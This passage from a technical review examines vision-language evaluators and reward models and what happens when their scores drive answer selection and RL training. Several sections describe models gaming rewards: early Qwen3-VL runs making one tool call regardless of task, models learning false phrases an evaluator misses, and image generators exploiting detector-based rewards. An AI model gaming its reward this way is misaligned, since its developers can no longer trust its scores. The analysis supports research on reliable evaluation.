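It's unclear whether TIM-PRM-8B is better than VisualPRM-8B, which doesn't use tools. Kuang and colleagues reported a score of 55.9 for VisualPRM-8B, but its developers reported 62.0.

Better visual evidence can fix only some of a process reward model's mistakes. Kuang and colleagues examined 57 steps that VisualPRM had misjudged and attributed 20 of the errors to perception. Another 25 were valid first or final steps that VisualPRM had scored too low, and they attribute these errors to the rollout labels it was trained on. TIM-PRM may have some of the same bias, because they kept only training examples whose verdicts agreed with confident rollout labels.

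Wang and colleagues present EVPV as the more efficient method because it doesn't call a tool at each step. By their estimate, TIM-PRM calls a tool for about 21% of steps. TIM-PRM would need about 12 calls in total for one ten-step solution and EVPV 11, or about 97 and 81 for eight such solutions to one problem. The difference in calls is modest, but the difference in running time could be larger or smaller because calls vary in length. Wang and colleagues give a formula for running time but no measurements.

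Some models can also examine the image themselves. ARM-Thinker (2025), a reward model, can crop an image before scoring an answer. A crop keeps a small object at full size when resizing the whole image would shrink it. *MindWatcher* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that can crop and zoom, locate objects, search for information and run Python code. The model answers questions rather than judging other models' answers, but an evaluator could use the same tools.

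A model with tools doesn't necessarily use them well. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes early training runs in which models learned to make a single tool call whatever the task, because that was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning. The developers added a reward that compares the number of calls with an expert's estimate of how many the task needs. For an evaluator, the number of calls matters less than whether it examined the part of the image needed to check the claim.

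### A detector's list for counting

GroundCount gives a VLM a written list of the objects that a detector found with a confidence of at least 0.5. Each entry gives the object's name, a number, its position in a three-by-three grid and the detector's confidence, as in "bowl 2 middle-left: 0.82". The VLM then answers questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?", which are similar to what a judge has to decide.

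| Model | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% |

Without a VLM, the detector got 72.8%. Ovis2.5-2B with the list did better than either the model or the detector alone, so the two must make somewhat different mistakes, and the model can correct some of the detector's. InternVL3.5-1B with the list did 10 points worse than the detector alone.

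Chen and colleagues suggest that InternVL3.5-1B's architecture is incompatible with written lists of this kind. But the model's accuracy rose by 4.8 points when they removed the confidence scores from the list, which would put it above its unaided accuracy. The list's format seems to be at least part of the problem.

False detections reduced accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold to 0.3, the list included more objects that weren't in the image, and all five models were less accurate than with the original list. Molmo2-4B lost 16.9 points and Ovis2.5-2B lost 15.0, which left both well below their unaided accuracy.

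The detector takes about 0.1 seconds per image. With the original list, Ovis2.5-2B's average time per question fell from 10.0 to 7.8 seconds because it spent less time rechecking the image. With the lower threshold, the models took between 4 and 55 seconds longer than without a list.

### Deciding when evidence on relations is too weak

The method in *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, published in August 2026, needs no training. It checks four kinds of claim: existence, position in the image, relations such as "left of", and relative depth. A detector draws boxes around the objects. The method compares the centres of the boxes to check left and right, and gives no verdict if their horizontal positions are nearly the same. For depth claims, a segmentation model also outlines each object so that a depth model can estimate its distance.

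It also rates the evidence for each object. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the object is present, the existence rating is

$$R_E = 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

The method gives a verdict on existence only if this rating is at least 0.75, so $p$ must be at least 0.875 or at most 0.125. A second rating, $R_L$, measures how clearly the detector located the object. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of its two best candidate boxes, then

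$$R_L = \min\bigl(\sigma(s_1),\ \sigma(s_1 - s_2)\bigr).$$

Two equally good candidates give a rating of at most 0.5. A third rating, $R_M$, is 1 except for depth claims, where it is low if the object's outline is small or the depth estimates within it vary a lot. The method combines the three ratings with a weighted geometric mean and abstains on a position or relation claim unless every object involved scores at least 0.75.

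The weights can determine whether the method abstains. Suppose the picture contains two similar dogs, so that $R_E$ is 0.95 and $R_L$ is 0.5 for "the dog". With equal weights, the combined rating is 0.78 and the method gives a verdict, although the detector can't identify which dog the claim is about. If $R_L$ has half the total weight and the other two ratings share the rest, the combined rating is 0.70 and the method abstains.

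People labelled 291 claims to test these verdicts. The method matched their labels on 94.8% of the claims, but most of the claims were true. For claims that the image contradicts, its F1 was 58.8% on each of the two datasets. The reported percentages imply that, in each dataset, it correctly identified five contradicted claims and made seven mistakes involving that label. These counts are too small to give a reliable error rate.

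Abstaining also leaves some answers without a complete verdict. The method gave a definite verdict on 85.6% of claims in RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. If abstentions were independent, it would reach a verdict on every claim in 46% of five-claim answers. The developer has to decide whether a claim without a verdict should pass, fail or go to a person.

Yang and colleagues used the method to correct a model's own reasoning, not to score another model's answers. When the evidence contradicts a claim, the model rewrites its reasoning from that step onwards. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 64.3% to 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 56.1% to 68.6% for InternVL3.5-8B. On 100 timed questions, the method increased InternVL3.5-8B's time per question from 0.9 to 2.5 seconds.

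RECAP, from September 2026, uses no detector. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, take a model's yes/no answer about a relation and ask the same model about the opposite relation. For each question $q$, they calculate

$$m(q) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid q) - \log p(\text{no} \mid q).$$

If the model answered "yes" to "Is the dog left of the woman?", the evidence for that answer is $m(\text{left}) - m(\text{right})$. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 when asked about left and 0.92 when asked about right. The evidence is then 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, so RECAP treats the answer as risky despite its high probability. If the probability for right were 0.05, the evidence would be 4.9. A "no" needs a different rule, because an object that isn't on the left isn't necessarily on the right. RECAP therefore accepts either strong evidence against the claim or strong evidence for its opposite.

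RECAP sets its threshold for weak evidence so that 80% of answers in a calibration set pass, then applies that threshold to new images. The labels in the calibration set determine whether it also rejects answers for low confidence.

The table covers the false claims on which the model's answer passed, and shows how often that answer was "yes". VSR consists of statements about photographs, and What'sUp uses controlled photographs of objects in different arrangements. The comparison method rejects the answers in which the model is least confident.

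| Model | VSR, confidence | VSR, RECAP | What'sUp, confidence | What'sUp, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 14.8% | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.6% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 70.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.5% | 54.6% | 75.8% | 58.0% |

RECAP reduced false acceptance in every case, but the choice of model affected it far more. InternVL3.5-8B still accepted about four in five of the false VSR claims on which its answer passed. A quota can't prevent this, because it passes 80% of answers even if most are unreliable.

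A developer with labelled calibration data may do better with a simple error predictor, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same labels using the model's answers to the individual questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on What'sUp, the predictor reduced false acceptance to 5.0%, compared with 19.3% for RECAP, but RECAP did somewhat better in the other five cases. RECAP's basic version needs about five probability calculations per answer, compared with two for plain confidence, and works only with models that reveal these probabilities.

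### When the detector is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the evaluator inherits the mistakes of whatever supplies its evidence. One of GroundCount's example photographs shows five young people skateboarding. The detector listed one skateboard but omitted two others because its confidence in them was too low. An evaluator that relied on this list would reject the true claim that there is more than one skateboard. The human audits found that detectors also reject many good generated images.

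EVPV is especially sensitive to missing facts. In a human check of 534 problems, the extractor found 91.5% of the facts that the solutions needed. If its misses were independent, about 36% of fully correct solutions with five visual claims would contain at least one claim with no matching fact. That claim would have support of 0, so even if the other four had support of 0.9, the gate would fall to about 0.01 and remove nearly all the reward from every visual step. The image also didn't support 26% of the relations that the extractor listed.

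One remedy is to have the evaluator abstain when the evidence is weak, and some results support this. On RealWorldQA, Yang and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.9%. Without the method's reliability ratings, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 62.9%. But the ratings catch mistakes only when the tools are uncertain. If the method gives a half-hidden cup a 5% chance of being present, it treats the cup as reliably absent. It then also marks every claim about the cup's position as contradicted, so one confident mistake can lead it to reject several true claims.

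Another reply is to let the evaluator check the evidence against the image instead of simply accepting it. This worked for Ovis2.5-2B, which was more accurate with the detector's list than the detector was alone. Wang and colleagues' verifier also needed both sources, and lost 12.5 points when it had the extracted facts without the image. But a weak model may not be able to combine the two, as InternVL3.5-1B shows, and even the better models did badly when the list contained many false detections.

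Outside evidence helps most when its errors differ from the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator and a detector each accept 30% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent and a claim must pass both checks, the combined system accepts only 9% of false claims but rejects about 10% of true ones. If they always make the same mistakes, the second check changes nothing. RECAP has this problem because it questions the same model twice, and a model that misperceives the scene may get both questions wrong. A detector is a separate model, but it can also make mistakes on small or half-hidden objects. Before adding a detector, developers should measure how often it and the evaluator are wrong about the same claims.

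## What happens when evaluators select answers or train models

An evaluator's mistakes start to matter when a developer acts on its scores. In Best-of-N selection, the scores determine which of several answers a user gets, but the model that wrote the answers stays the same. Training uses the scores to change the model, so the model can learn the evaluator's recurring mistakes.

### Choosing the best of eight answers

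Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether judges that do well on VL-RewardBench also select better answers. Two models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, wrote eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. Six judges then compared the answers in pairs and chose one per question. Using the answers chosen by GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the gain from selection was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's.

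Six judges are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99. The second result also adds less evidence than it seems to, because both results come from the same six judges.

The choice of task is a bigger problem, because a judge that can solve an exam question can pick the answer that matches its own without being good at checking a description of a photograph. MMMU-Pro was also one of the two sources of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so part of the benchmark resembles the task it is supposed to predict. Most of the benchmark's pairs concern hallucination, but stronger judges tend to do better on both kinds of pair, and six judges are too few to tell which skill produced the gain. In a direct test, judges would choose among descriptions of photographs, and people would then count the false claims in the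 chosen ones.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many recent methods train models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes every token (piece of text) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The procedure also limits how far each update can go and penalises the model for drifting from its original version.

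Suppose a model counts the kitchen chairs four times, answering "three" three times and "four" once, and four is correct. An answer key gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the advantages are +1.73 for "four" and −0.58 for each "three". An evaluator that accepts "three" and rejects "four" reverses the signs, giving each wrong answer +0.58 and the correct one −1.73. If the evaluator accepts all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A false acceptance therefore does the most harm when the evaluator also gives the true answer a lower score.

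### How Perceval marks false phrases

A single reward for a whole answer treats its true and false phrases alike. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, tried to solve this with Perceval, a process reward model that identifies individual false phrases. Perceval receives the image, question and answer, and writes out a check of each claim about the image. It then either declares the answer correct or quotes the phrases that are wrong. A program finds those phrases in the answer and marks their tokens for a penalty. If Perceval changes a word when copying a phrase, the program can't find the phrase and its tokens aren't penalized.

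Models, rather than people, labelled Perceval's training data. Min and colleagues took most of the images and questions from visual search datasets, which ask about particular objects in large images. An open VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the answers, so the errors were ones a VLM had actually made. A stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then marked the false phrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models that almost always reported the usual number of legs for Vo and colleagues' altered animals, so Perceval may have learned to accept the same mistakes.

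During training, Perceval adjusts the advantage of each token. If $m_t$ is 1 for a token in a marked phrase and 0 for any other, the new advantage is

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues set it to 0.1. In an answer with an advantage of −1, a false phrase gets −1.1, so training discourages it slightly more than the rest. In an answer with an advantage of +1, it gets 0.9. Training still makes the false phrase more likely, only by a little less than the words around it. Even with $\alpha = 1$ the adjusted advantage would be zero, so this formula can never discourage a false phrase in an answer that the outcome reward favours.

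Training can still discourage a false phrase that also appears in unsuccessful answers. Suppose half the answers in each group are right, so that the advantages are +1 and −1, and a share $p$ of the answers containing the phrase are right. The average push on the phrase is then

$$0.9p - 1.1(1-p) = 2p - 1.1.$$

It is negative when $p$ is below 55%. Without Perceval the cut-off would be 50%, so the penalty matters mainly for false phrases that have little to do with whether the final answer is right. If a model describes a nonexistent cat whenever it counts the chairs correctly, training will still reinforce that description.

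### Perceval's gains

Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with and without Perceval. The table shows how many questions each version answered correctly on V*, the benchmark about small objects in large images.

| Model and type of question | Before training | GRPO alone | GRPO with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, attributes (115 questions) | 66 | 100 | 104 |
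| 3B, positions (76) | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| 7B, attributes (115) | 70 | 98 | 99 |
| 7B, positions (76) | 49 | 63 | 66 |

Ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, accounts for most of the improvement. The paper highlights a rise from 86.95% to 90.43% as a gain in judging position, but its results table lists those figures as the smaller model's scores on attributes, such as colour. The rise is from 100 correct answers to 104. Even if the model trained with Perceval gained those four questions and lost none, chance would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight. The same model gained two questions on position.

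The other benchmarks provide somewhat better evidence. Counting V* as one benchmark, Perceval improved on GRPO alone in seven of eight benchmarks at each model size. Most of the gains were small, and differences of about a point mean little because the same 3-billion-parameter setting has a ChartQA score of 86.48% in one table and 85.04% in another. The gains extended to mathematics, although Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions during training.

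With a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.3$), the smaller model answered 150 V* questions correctly, fewer than the 153 it answered with no penalty. Min and colleagues suggest that this happened because the penalty also fell on harmless words within the marked phrases. Penalizing true phrases that Perceval marked as false could also have lowered the score. Min and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on four of the benchmarks they used to report results, so the reported gains on those four are probably slightly too high.

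Perceval can also correct answers after training. When it marks a phrase, the system cuts off the answer just before that phrase and has the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, the smaller model answered 171 of the 191 V* questions correctly, compared with 164 for a majority vote over 16 answers. On position questions, voting got 58 of 76 right whether the model wrote 4, 8 or 16 answers, while cutting and rewriting got 62. Voting would be expected to level off like this if the model repeats the same errors across samples. The comparison doesn't count the computation needed to run Perceval after each attempt.

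### A falling number of flagged errors

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. Min and colleagues tested for this by plotting the share of answers in which Perceval found a false phrase. The share fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a continuing fall would have suggested that the model was learning to write false phrases that Perceval misses, and that the levelling off shows genuine improvement.

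The plot can't show this, because Perceval both supplies the penalty and measures success. In the invented example below, each answer contains at most one false claim, and the evaluator misses every error of certain kinds.

| Share of answers | Before training | After, if missed errors stay the same | After, if missed errors increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error the evaluator flags | 21% | 2% | 2% |
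| With an error it misses | 9% | 9% | 28% |
| With any error | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| False answers that the evaluator accepts | 30% | 82% | 93% |

The share of flagged answers falls from 21% to 2% in both cases, but the model improves in only one. A model could also get fewer flags by saying less about the image, much as mentioning fewer objects can improve a caption's CHAIR score.

The last row matters even when the model hasn't learned to exploit the evaluator. Training removes the errors that the evaluator can detect, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it can't. A false-acceptance rate of 30% on a benchmark can therefore rise to 82% on the trained model's answers, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Measuring this increase requires people to label answers from both before and after training.

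### Rewards from known answers

Developers can avoid much of this problem when they already know the correct answer. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, trained VLMs to estimate distances, depths and sizes, using scenes with known measurements. An exact-match reward works badly for such questions. If every estimate in a group is slightly wrong, they all get 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Their reward instead falls smoothly with the squared error $e$:

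$$r = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(k e)}.$$

The value of $k$ rises from 1 to 100 during training. If a chair is 2 metres away and the model estimates 2.5 metres, then $e = 0.25$. That estimate receives a reward of about 0.88 early in training and almost none late in training. An estimate of 4 metres receives only 0.04 even at the start.

Jiao and colleagues also multiply the advantage by a power of this reward, so that accurate answers have more influence. But this weakens the correction of inaccurate answers. With a power of 1, an estimate with a reward of 0.04 and an advantage of −1 ends up with an advantage of −0.04, so training hardly discourages it.

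For counts, a similar graded reward is $\exp(-|\text{error}|/\tau)$, where a larger $\tau$ gives more credit for near misses. With $\tau = 1$, a count that is off by one gets a reward of 0.37 and a count that is off by two gets 0.14. In the kitchen with four chairs, "three" would get a negative advantage if another answer in the group said "four", but a positive one if all the others said "two". In the second case, the reward reinforces a false claim because it is the closest to the true count in the group. This can be a useful step in training, but a developer using the same score to pass or fail claims would need a threshold close to 1.

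An answer key can contain wrong labels, and it doesn't catch false statements that come before a correct final answer. But its errors don't depend on how the model phrases its answer, so the model has less opportunity to exploit them.

### Training image generators on detector scores

When images are generated, the prompt states the correct count, but the objects in the picture still have to be counted. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to count them and applies the graded formula with $\tau = 1$. For the prompt "three apples", a correct picture earns 0.37 if the detector misses a half-hidden apple, while a picture with four apples earns the full reward of 1 if the detector misses one. A generator trained on this reward could learn to draw the apples further apart, which would be harmless, or to partly hide the extra ones.

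SpatialReward first has a VLM turn the prompt into a list of requirements, including things the picture should not contain. Detectors and other specialised models then check presence, number, colour, orientation, depth and written text. For relations such as "on" or "above", Qwen2.5-VL receives the detectors' bounding boxes and the results of these checks, reasons step by step and gives a score. The final reward adds the scores for the required relations and subtracts those for the excluded ones.

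Zhou and colleagues trained two generators with Flow-GRPO (2025), a framework that applies GRPO to image generation and can use detector-based scores as rewards. The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For comparison, they also trained one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with other rewards. PickScore and ImageReward are reward models that predict which pictures people prefer, and UnifiedReward is based on a VLM. SpatRelBench is Zhou and colleagues' own test of more complex relations.

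| Reward used in training | GenEval, two objects | GenEval, counting | GenEval, position | GenEval, overall | SpatRelBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL's score | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| PickScore | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| ImageReward | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
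| SpatialReward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Training on Qwen2.5-VL's score made the generator worse at drawing two requested objects and at drawing the right number of objects. If that score rose during training, as one would expect, correctness fell as the reward increased. Training on ImageReward did narrower harm, lowering the counting score while raising the overall score. GenEval measured correctness with a detector, and its results drift from human judgement as generators change, so people might not see the same decline.

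SpatialReward's own GenEval result may be too high, because GenEval also relies on a detector, which gives an advantage to a generator trained to satisfy detectors. When Zhou and colleagues removed the detectors and other specialised models from the reward, the GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 70.3%, close to the untrained model's 67%. Exploiting the detector probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since a generator trained with UnifiedReward reached 89%. But the SpatialReward-trained generator's GenEval position score of 0.98 overstates how well it renders spatial relations. On SpatRelBench, which is also scored by specialised models, it scored only 0.43 on complex relations and 0.55 on three-dimensional ones.

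People labeled 500 pictures to test the reward model. SpatialReward's verdicts matched their labels 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the next best reward model. Zhou and colleagues don't divide the other 21% into false acceptances and false rejections. GPT-4o made the pictures, so the test also doesn't show how well SpatialReward judges pictures from a generator trained using its scores.

Image quality changed little. An automatic aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.23 for Stable Diffusion and rose from 6.13 to 6.15 for the other generator, FLUX.1-dev. For Stable Diffusion, measured quality fell slightly while spatial scores rose, although the aesthetic score is itself an automated evaluator.

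### Extra rewards only for correct answers

One way to limit the harm from an evaluator's mistakes is to let it influence only answers already known to be correct. Argos, described in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025), does this. The model being trained names objects in its reasoning and gives a point in the image for each. Argos then chooses which tools to use for that answer. For a photograph, a detector finds the named object, a second model outlines it, and the point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline. A larger model also estimates how well the reasoning supports the answer.

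A wrong final answer earns 0 whatever the tools report. A correct one earns

$$R = \frac{1 + s + 0.1\,q}{2.1},$$

where $s$ is the share of points that fall on their objects and $q$ is the score for reasoning. With perfect reasoning, a correct answer earns 1 if every point is right and 0.52 if every point is wrong. Tool errors can therefore change the order of the correct answers, but can't put a wrong answer above a correct one.

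Scoring the points can still reward false claims. If the model points to a dog and calls it a cat, the detector may return a box around the dog because the dog is the best match for "cat". The score also averages over only the points the model gives. A model that points correctly at four chairs but puts a fifth point in the wrong place scores 0.8, and it could raise this to 1 by leaving out the fifth point.

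Tan and colleagues claim that Argos reduces reward exploitation. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained one copy of a model with Argos and another with rewards for the final answer alone. The accuracy of the points fell rapidly in the copy trained without Argos. But Argos rewards accurate points, so the copy trained with it should do better on that measure. The other copy's rewards did not depend on its points, so it may have become less accurate without exploiting anything. Its accuracy on separate validation questions also fell, which is stronger evidence for Argos, though it comes from a single small comparison.

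The benefit may also depend on the kind of claim. In another small experiment, adding the reward for points raised accuracy from 86.7% to 87.5% on SugarCrepe, which tests for replaced or added objects, among other changes. On CounterCurate, which asks about left and right or up and down, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.9%. Both differences are small, but there is no sign that checking where objects are taught the model their relative positions. This is plausible because a model can correctly point to a dog and a woman and still confuse left with right.

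### Verifiers for plans and for boxes

Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) used evaluators to train a system called VALOR without an answer key in *No Labels, No Problem*. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads a question about an image and writes a plan and a short program, which calls a detector, a depth model and a VLM to get the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks whether the plan is logical and covers the attributes and relations in the question, and whether the program follows the plan. Ordinary code checks the format and syntax.

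None of these checks uses the image, so a program that counts the detector's boxes for "chair" can get full marks even if the detector misses two chairs. The results are consistent with this limitation. Training on 800 questions raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.9% on Omni3D-Bench, which requires reasoning about objects in three dimensions. Accuracy fell slightly on two counting benchmarks, from 50.1% to 49.5% on TallyQA and from 68.6% to 67.6% on CountBenchQA.

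Marsili and Gkioxari improved the detector separately. They lowered its confidence threshold so that it returned too many boxes, then used a VLM to remove the wrong ones and the duplicates. They retrained the detector on the remaining 30,826 boxes. With the same programs and the retrained detector, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.9% on CountBenchQA and from 70.3% to 75.6% on VSR, which tests spatial relations in photographs. Checking visual evidence therefore improved counting, which checking plans had not done. VALOR still trailed ordinary VLMs on CountBenchQA, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 82.5% by answering directly.

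They also compared Gemini's rewards with their own for 100 outputs. The two agreed in 87 cases, and Gemini was too strict in most of the others, so it was too generous in at most six. The false-acceptance rate depends on how many of the 100 outputs were faulty. Six false acceptances would be a rate of 10% if 60 outputs were faulty, but 50% if only 12 were. The choice of verifier mattered a great deal, since Qwen3-8B agreed with the human rewards in only 15% of cases.

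Marsili and Gkioxari report a "precision" of 0.75 for the boxes, but they divide the correct boxes by the total of correct, wrong and missed ones. Precision normally leaves out the missed boxes, so the usual figure would be at least 0.75, which means at most a quarter of the accepted boxes were wrong.

These checks come closest to measuring false acceptances in the training data, but they don't show whether the rate changed as the model learned. The other studies that trained on an evaluator's scores provide less evidence. Min and colleagues counted Perceval's own flags, Zhou and colleagues tested their reward on another generator's pictures, and Tan and colleagues report the accuracy of the trained model but not of the tools used to reward it. Measuring the change would take little labelling. With 100 false claims from the start of training and 100 from the end, a false-acceptance rate near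 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 points each time, which is precise enough to detect a rise as large as the one in the invented example.
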